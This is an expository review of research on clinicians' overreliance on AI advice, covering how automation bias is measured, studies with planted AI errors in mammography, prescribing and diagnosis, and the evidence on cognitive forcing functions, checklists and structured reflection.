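# Cognitive forcing functions and Socratic questioning as checks on clinicians' overreliance on AI advice

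## How clinicians come to accept wrong AI advice, and how it is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, recommendation or warning about a patient. Clinicians sometimes follow its advice when it is wrong, even in cases they would have judged correctly alone. Researchers have proposed two remedies that act at the moment of decision. A cognitive forcing function requires the clinician to think or do something before accepting the advice. Socratic questioning leads the clinician through questions about evidence, assumptions and alternatives without supplying the answer. Whether either one works depends on why clinicians accept wrong advice and how experimenters measure that acceptance.

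In one breast imaging experiment, radiologists read mammograms with a new program that appeared to analyse each image, displayed a heatmap and proposed a category from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for rating breast images. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that this category helps doctors decide what happens to the patient next. The program's first ten proposals were correct, but some later ones were wrong, and the radiologists had to enter their own rating each time. Those with little experience entered the correct category about four times in five when the program's proposal was correct, but only about one time in five when it was wrong.

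### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong, and it can be just as harmful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish what kept the physicians from using the model's good advice.

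A person can distrust a system and still do what it recommends. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them, which a questionnaire about trust would not have detected.

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It leads clinicians to make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients,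 and every patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. Without alerts, students missed 49% of the unsafe drugs. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. In a third set of scenarios, the software failed to flag the unsafe drug and raised an alert about a safe one. Students then missed 78% of the unsafe drugs and withheld the safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Students had been told in the instructions that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a drug reference from the alert itself.

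Wrong AI advice can lead clinicians to miss more cancers without leading them to raise more false alarms. A July 2026 study in *Radiology*, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed and so left unmarked, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The study was a small pilot with a test set deliberately heavy in AI errors, but it suggests that a remedy aimed only at the moment of accepting a recommendation would miss a good part of the problem, because when the tool misses a cancer there is no recommendation to accept.

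### Counting it

Experimenters can score advice as wrong only if they know the right answer, so they usually take cases with an established diagnosis and plant errors in the advice for some of them. They then count separately how often people accept the wrong advice and how often they reject the right advice.

Overall accuracy does not show the difference. Suppose two clinicians each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20.

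| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 16 of 20 = 80% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Underreliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 16 of 80 = 20% |

Both clinicians are right 80 times, but A follows four fifths of the wrong advice and B follows one fifth. The rate of agreement with the AI (92% for A, 68% for B) is no better than accuracy as a measure of overreliance, because it combines agreement with correct advice and agreement with wrong advice.

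The difference shows up when the AI changes. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *o* is overreliance and *u* is underreliance, then in a yes-or-no task

accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e*(1 − *o*).

If both clinicians keep the same habits but use a worse system that errs in 40 of 100 cases, A gets 65 right and B still gets 80. With a better system that errs in only 10, A gets 87 or 88 and B again gets 80. Which habit is preferable depends on how often the AI errs and how much each kind of mistake harms the patient.

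Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of accuracy and agreement as measures. They searched for experiments that assessed reliance by whether the advice was correct, and kept 22 of the 729 results. Twenty of those tested novices, so this literature has mostly measured the behaviour of people without expertise in the task.

Counting how often clinicians accept wrong advice can overstate overreliance, since a clinician may reach the same wrong answer without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions from the physician in some. Thirteen family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong,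 the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. More than two thirds of the apparent overreliance would therefore have occurred without the advice. The 17-point difference may be a real effect or chance (P = .09). One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The other way to separate coincidence from influence is to ask for the clinician's answer before showing the advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) did this for 1,300 readings of ear images. Clinicians and AI disagreed at first in 499 of them. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They refused it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Over the whole set, 384 initial errors became correct after AI support and 46 correct diagnoses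 became wrong, so reporting only the 46 would misrepresent the AI's overall effect.

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice is itself a forcing function, known as deciding first, so experiments that use this method may understate how much people would rely on advice that simply appears on the screen. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took people through the decision in steps.

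### Planted errors in front of radiologists and physicians

The mammography case above comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggested categories themselves. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the system a good record, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job.

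These very large drops do not measure overreliance alone. Nobody read the mammograms without AI advice, so part of each drop may come from losing correct advice rather than from following wrong advice. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a reader can be wrong without choosing the category the AI suggested. Better evidence that wrong advice swayed readers is that inexperienced readers leaned further towards suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced group, which had only five readers.

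Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Of the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, but it does show that the sharp drop in senior radiologists' performance in the mammography experiment is not universal.

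Training in the use of AI is another plausible protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of instruction on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician worked through six vignettes (written cases) in 75 minutes, with recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o available alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors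 should be able to identify. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Blinded physicians graded the answers using criteria from *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the plan registered before the trial. Participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for the final choice and for sensible next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

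Those averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on the three with errors. Some of that loss would again come from the absence of good advice, but the trial had no group working without AI to show how much. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped. The training may have helped a good deal, but it left these physicians vulnerable to errors that the researchers expected trained doctors to catch.

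### Why people do not check

The usual explanation is the dual-process account, in which people judge either by fast, intuitive thinking or by slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking uses shortcuts, and "the computer is usually right" is a good shortcut most of the time. On this account, a clinician accepts bad advice because nothing prompted her to switch to slow thinking. The case for forcing functions follows almost directly, since they are designed to prompt that switch.

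Too little thought may not fully explain why clinicians accept wrong advice. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. Thinking for longer will not help a doctor identify a disease they do not know. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some participants followed bad advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. The eye-tracking data in the July 2026 mammography study fit this pattern. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers fixated slightly less often than when unaided (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes were small compared with the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

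Clinicians also accept wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as an AI's for some and as a human expert's for others. It lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

Having the AI explain its advice has often failed to help clinicians spot bad reasoning. An explanation can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the advice came with an explanation, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

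In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain overreliance without assuming that people are gullible. They argue that people compare, perhaps without noticing, the effort of checking the AI's advice with what they stand to gain from checking it. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, few will bother, and earlier experiments had mostly used explanations of that sort. In a reading-comprehension question, for example, following the AI's written rationale takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

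Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In hard mazes, where solving them alone took much more effort than checking the AI's explanation, explanations reduced it. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard. Forcing functions had already reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment, and the researchers interpret them as another way of changing the effort involved.

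The account fits some of the clinical results, although many clinical questions lack an answer that is as easy to verify as the exit of a maze. A reader can check a false alarm on a mammogram by looking again at one marked spot, but checking that the software has missed nothing requires reading the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to lighten. That would explain why the ten mammography readers did worse with the tool on the cancers it missed but not on its false alarms, although the study wasn't designed to test this idea. Sánchez suggests that language models pose a similar problem because they produce a finished diagnosis in fluent prose, and verifying it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

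It also predicts that some explanations should work, and medicine has at least one example. In an experiment covered by HealthManagement in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists received GPT-4's advice, mistakes included, as a bare diagnosis, as a ranked list of five or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning diagnosed most accurately. As with clinicians A and B, overall accuracy does not show how much wrong advice they followed.

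### Whether these measurements matter for patients

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) question whether reliance is the right thing to measure. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, they argue that experiments of this kind reduce clinical work to accepting or rejecting a single output. In practice, clinicians use only part of a recommendation, and they may receive it as a bedside alert or after they have already written the order. The AI's task is also usually only part of the clinician's. A wrong AI diagnosis may still lead a doctor to order a test or bring the patient back sooner, and the experiment would score this as a failure even if the patient ended up better off.

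*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that its physicians chose only between giving and withholding a treatment, and that they weren't told about the medical history and other illnesses that would inform a real decision, or whether anyone had validated the AI.

Evidence from live clinics is scarce and mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help could be told apart from the notes of those who did not. They could be told apart only at roughly chance level, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of an older technology, automated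 electrocardiogram readings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting that they did not need.

Another criticism of the laboratory experiments is the high error rate of their AI advice. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the rate of systems in clinical use. That is not true of every system. He also reports that a sepsis warning model deployed in hundreds of US hospitals missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A lower error rate also need not mean less overreliance. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails, so a very accurate system would make fewer wrong suggestions,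 but clinicians might follow a larger share of them.

Sivaraman and colleagues would keep reliance measures but make them more realistic, for example by having radiologists write out a diagnosis in their own words. The trial of AI-trained physicians partly did this by grading the evidence physicians cited and the next steps they proposed. A doctor who accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis but ordered the right test would have earned points for the test. The group shown planted errors still scored lower.

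## Forcing strategies in medicine before AI: checklists, time-outs and instructions to slow down

In engineering, a forcing function is a design feature that blocks an action until the user has done something else. Many automatic cars, for example, will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. Hospitals also use forcing functions. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives the example of removing concentrated potassium solutions from wards so that nobody can inject one by mistake. The paper describes forcing functions of varying strength, from absolute barriers like this one to explicit if-then rules to mild encouragement.

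A wrong diagnosis is harder to block, because nobody on the ward yet knows it is wrong. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed putting the forcing function into the doctor's own thinking instead. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that cognitive errors underlie most misdiagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to catch them by monitoring how they reason. He described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific ones aimed at known traps. One such trap, mentioned in the University of Maryland teaching series UMEM Educational Pearls, is mistaking a head injury for drunkenness. A doctor with a specific strategy for it would always consider bleeding inside the skull before blaming a patient's confusion on alcohol.

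The doctor has to notice the risky situation, recall the rule and apply it, all without an outside prompt. Designers of AI interfaces later built such a prompt into the software, which can withhold its advice until the clinician has completed a required step.

### Training clinicians about bias

Croskerry and colleagues distinguish education, which aims at a clinician's future decisions, from strategies the clinician applies while working on a current patient. Croskerry's original strategies fit both categories, since clinicians learn them in a course and must later apply them.

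Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2015), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested such a course on 191 medical students during a four-week emergency medicine rotation. Of these, 145 learned forcing strategies and 46 did not. All of them then diagnosed six computer-based cases:

- Two cases had a second diagnosis that a student could miss by stopping at the first. Among trained students 54% found it, against 48% of the others.
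- Two had an uncommon diagnosis where a more familiar one would come to mind first. In both groups 45% got it right.
- Two had no second diagnosis, as a check on whether training made students see things that weren't there. Among trained students 64% reported one anyway, against 77% of the others.

None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 46 untrained students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

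Other studies of training have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study in which final-year students who had learned about bias did better than a control group on five cases. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, Ginsburg (2025) considers the research mixed but leaning towards a benefit across various outcome measures. Some of those measures are weak. In another study from the emergency medicine review, residents (doctors in specialist training) reported knowing more about forcing strategies after a simulation and teaching, but this does not show that their diagnoses became more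 accurate.

### Steps at the moment of decision

Checklists have worked best outside diagnosis. Croskerry and colleagues cite a five-procedure checklist that reduced bloodstream infections from catheters, and a surgical checklist that reduced deaths and complications. Both consist largely of actions that a colleague can see, but nobody can see whether a doctor has really considered an alternative diagnosis.

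A diagnostic checklist may contain general steps, such as "consider alternatives", or a list of diseases that could explain a symptom. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Students who gave only a final diagnosis were right 49% of the time. Those who also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered were right 53% of the time, which was not reliably better. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. They were right 75% of the time when the list included the correct diagnosis and 43% of the time when it did not.

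The drop from 49% to 43% may be chance. Still, students with an incomplete list took longer per case than those with no list (4 minutes 20 seconds against 2 minutes 59 seconds) and were more confident in their answers (68 against 59 on a scale from 10 to 100), without being more accurate. The instructions had warned them that the correct diagnosis might be missing. The result is relevant to AI because an incomplete list is similar to wrong AI advice.

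A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician or team reviews the working diagnosis before acting on it. Considering the opposite means deliberately looking for evidence against one's first impression. Ruling out the worst case means excluding the most dangerous explanation before settling on a harmless one. For example, a doctor considers bleeding around the brain before calling a headache benign.

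The evidence for these forms was thin when Croskerry and colleagues collected it. Their example for time-outs was the planned time-out in the operating room. In psychology experiments, considering the opposite had made people's judgements less biased, although the effect was marginal in one of them. They could list no published example for ruling out the worst case. They also had none for an early version of deciding first that they had noticed among some emergency physicians, who avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves.

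Different biases may also need different forcing strategies. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a delay or a second hypothesis may be enough to make a doctor less attached to a first impression. A doctor who reads every new finding as support for that impression often needs a more demanding step, such as deliberately searching for evidence against it.

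### The SLOW trial

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, combined several of these steps into a mnemonic, SLOW, and tested it in a randomised trial. S stands for "sure?", L for "look", "lacking" and "link", O for "opposite" and W for "worst case scenario", and the word itself is a reminder to slow down. The researchers recruited doctors and medical students from Britain, Ireland and North America, partly through social media. Each participant worked through ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. People in the SLOW group first read a short introduction to the tool, and after every case they had to complete the checklist on screen before they could continue. A clock counted upwards to create some time pressure, but there was no time limit.

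The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct answers out of ten and the control group 3.1 (P = 0.49). No single case showed a reliable difference either.

About three quarters of the 300 people recruited dropped out or gave unusable answers, most of them quitting after one or two cases. O'Sullivan and Schofield report 76 usable participants, though their tables show 37 in each group. They had calculated that they needed about 168. The result is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the tool to 0.45 more. The interval still narrowly excludes the 10% improvement the researchers had planned for, which is at least half a case on a ten-case test.

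That interpretation assumes that the people who finished the trial were comparable across the two groups. Randomisation makes groups similar at the start, but it does not guarantee that the quarter who finished were still similar. Equal numbers finished in each group, so the checklist itself probably did not make people drop out. But hurried doctors, who might benefit most from a forced pause, were probably also the most likely to quit, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

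The tool also failed to slow people down reliably. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds over the ten cases and the control group 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case, which is small given how much participants varied. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist. If they did, the trial didn't show whether real reflection would have helped. The result is still discouraging for anyone designing such a tool, because a step that people can complete with a few clicks may not force any thinking. The researchers also suspect that doctors who would not engage with the tool at home would not use it on a busy ward.

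The interviews were more encouraging. Twenty doctors and students at an Edinburgh hospital talked through the cases, three quarters of them with the tool. They rarely changed an answer, but did so slightly more often when they used SLOW. Many who had made an error added precautions to their plan after considering the opposite, which made the plan safer even where the diagnosis stayed wrong. Counting correct answers would not capture that benefit, much as Sivaraman and colleagues complain that reliance experiments do not capture a sensible follow-up test. However, interviewees could hardly click through a checklist without thinking while a researcher listened, and explaining one's reasoning aloud is already a form of slow thinking. The first author also knew some of the interviewees. O'Sullivan and Schofield did not recommend the tool for routine use.

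### Telling doctors to take their time

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 computer-based cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents tested in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 tested in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent longer on each case (89 seconds, compared with 69 for the quick group), but its accuracy was almost the same (45.0%, compared with 44.5%).

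The researchers compared two successive years of residents without randomising them, so a difference between the cohorts could have hidden a small effect. Wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than right ones in both groups, but this does not show that thinking longer does harm, because people spend longer on cases they find hard. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of surgical trainees, similarly found that those given 30 minutes for their cases made no fewer errors than those given 15, and that a checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference.

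### Structured reflection

Deliberate reflection, which Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed, gives the doctor specific steps to follow in the extra time. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but does not see. Finally, she proposes alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.

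*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) reports an experiment in which 42 residents in Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some by quick pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved accuracy in complex cases but made no difference in simple ones.

Mamede's group later tried to induce an error and then correct it. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam evaluated a set of diagnoses and then quickly diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalikes and 2.19 on the other cases, which suggests that the earlier diagnoses had misled them. Their score on the lookalikes rose to 2.03 after structured reflection. First-year residents showed no such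 effect from the earlier diagnoses, but reflection was also followed by an improvement in their score, from 2.03 to 2.31. No residents reviewed the cases without structured reflection for comparison, so part of the gain may come from seeing the cases twice.

Reviews of this literature are cautiously positive. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, judged forcing strategies and guided reflection to be consistently helpful. But Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested short and long versions of guided reflection on 186 students and found that neither affected accuracy. A review by Mamede and Schmidt (2017), *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, may explain the conflict. It found that reflection helped most when the instructions made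 doctors confront the evidence in the case, and that other kinds of reflection gave contradictory results.

The best single estimate comes from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). That would put the average person using a tool ahead of about 58% of people without one. The meta-analysis identified no factor that made a tool work better.

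Reflection takes time, which a small gain might not justify. In an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center argued that doctors have time to reflect only selectively. The experiment did not show how doctors would know when to reflect.

### Bias or missing knowledge

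Researchers disagree about why these steps have had so little effect. Croskerry and others hold that most diagnostic errors come from bias, where the doctor knows enough to reach the right diagnosis but a mental shortcut leads her to the wrong one. *10 tips for clinical educators* and Ginsburg repeat this claim as settled. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, give knowledge the central role. In their account, fast thinking retrieves possible diagnoses from experience and slow thinking applies formal knowledge, so a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge can make mistakes with either.

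Experiments show that bias can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, residents read a Wikipedia entry on a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like that disease and 0.70 on comparable cases that did not. It is much harder to establish how often bias causes errors in practice, because investigators usually look for it after they know the outcome. ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a study in which specialists in diagnostic error reviewed the same ambiguous cases with different endings. When the ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, the share of cases in which they saw an error rose from 8% to 60%. They also could not agree on which bias was to blame.

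Knowledge can protect doctors even from errors that look like pure bias. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, randomised 91 Brazilian medical residents to spend two hours on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The exercise did not teach them about bias. They worked out which findings separate one disease from another and checked their answers against those of experts. A week later, the researchers tried to mislead them with a lookalike case. Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on the misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group.

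If doctors' errors come mostly from bias, almost any pause should help, because the doctor already knows enough to correct herself. If they come mostly from missing knowledge, a pause should help only when she knows something relevant that she has not yet used. It would do little in easy cases, which she gets right anyway, or in cases that require knowledge she lacks.

The second prediction fits the trials better, since general instructions to slow down had almost no effect while structured reflection helped with complex cases. It is less clear which prediction the SLOW trial supports. O'Sullivan and Schofield say that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, yet 73 of 74 participants gave a wrong answer to the one about base rates (how common a disease is to begin with). They might not have known enough statistics to solve it, however long they thought.

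These trials dealt with mistakes that doctors made without AI advice. A clinician who abandons a correct diagnosis because the AI suggests a wrong one is in a different position, since she knew enough to get it right. Under either view, a pause could help her.

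## Making clinicians decide first, wait or ask for the advice

The simplest way for software to force a pause is to hide the AI's advice until the clinician records an answer, a timer runs out, or the clinician asks for the advice.

When clinicians must decide first, they see only the case and enter a diagnosis or plan. The software then shows the AI's answer, and they keep their own or change it. If the two answers differ, they should want to know why. The design fails if they drop a sound answer as soon as the AI contradicts it, or if they consider the case finished and barely read the advice. Clinicians in a hurry can also enter anything just to see the AI's answer.

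With a forced wait, the clinician sees the case and a message that the AI is still processing it. The advice appears after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds. Ideally, she forms a hypothesis while she waits and then checks the AI's explanation against it. But the wait leaves no record of what she thought, and she may spend the time on another task.

When advice is available on request, the AI's suggestion stays hidden unless the clinician clicks a button. People may read advice more carefully when they have asked for it, and unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea can make them resist it. This is the least demanding of the designs. It fails when clicking becomes a habit, because the advice then appears about as quickly as it would have without the button. It also doesn't help clinicians who are wrong but too confident to ask. In the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, looking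 at the advice was also optional, and errors planted in it still lowered their scores.

### The food-substitution experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took cognitive forcing from medicine, applied it to AI advice and tested all three designs. Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so the researchers chose a task that laypeople could do. Paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so a random guess would find the right ingredient about 10% of the time and the full answer about 1%.

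The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. For each meal, the screen listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the AI recommended replacing the one with the second most, which contained few. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph of the meal.

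Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. The first question in each block was for practice. Some interfaces had no AI. Others showed the AI's advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The rest made people decide before seeing the advice, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only on request. The researchers recruited 260 people and analysed data from 199. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate.

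| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Full answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's full answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
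| Full answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. On the stricter measure, which also requires the replacement to match, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

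Forcing did not improve performance over the whole set of questions. The published averages suggest why. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions,

overall accuracy = 0.75 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.25 × (accuracy when it is wrong).

Let *x* be accuracy on the three-quarters of questions where the AI was right. For the choice of ingredient to remove, plain explanations give 56 = 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 8, so *x* is about 72%. The forcing designs give 57 = 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 27, so *x* is about 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right, which offset most of the benefit of the 19-point gain where it was wrong. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and a 5-point difference could be chance. Still, it fits what one would expect if the pauses made people more sceptical of all the advice without making them much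 better at telling good advice from bad.

Deciding first, waiting and asking did not differ reliably from one another. This is a little surprising for deciding first, because people in that condition began by answering without the AI, so about half of them should have had the right ingredient before the wrong advice appeared. Unless they did far better than the pooled figure of 27%, many of them must then have given up a correct answer. If so, recording an answer is not enough to make a person defend it. Deferring to the AI was still reasonable for anyone who could not spot the error, since it was right 75% of the time and people on their own only 42%.

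The researchers tested only one task, and the only stake was a small bonus for the top performers. They expect the results to carry over to other settings because experts also use mental shortcuts. The results may not carry over to medicine, because a wrong diagnosis seldom comes with a mistake as visible as a missing potato.

### Biased advice about mental health emergencies

A later experiment, reported by Vejandla and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, had a more discouraging result. Its 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with biased recommendations from an AI. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment, had already found that such recommendations could sway both clinicians and non-experts in mental health crises. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and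 colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the three forcing interventions in Vejandla's experiment reduced the bias, and they did particularly little for participants low in need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

One plausible explanation is the kind of error involved. In the food experiment, each mistake was visible in the photograph, but bias is a pattern across many recommendations. If an AI overestimates the danger from members of one group, each warning may look reasonable on its own, especially if the description of the emergency is ambiguous. Someone who pauses over a single case would see nothing that marks the recommendation as wrong, and might even think of more reasons to agree with it. If that is what happened, forcing functions would work best against errors that a careful person can detect from the case itself.

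Another explanation is that people differ in need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. A pause cannot make people think, and those low in this trait may just wait it out. Buçinca and colleagues also found that most of the benefit went to people high in the trait.

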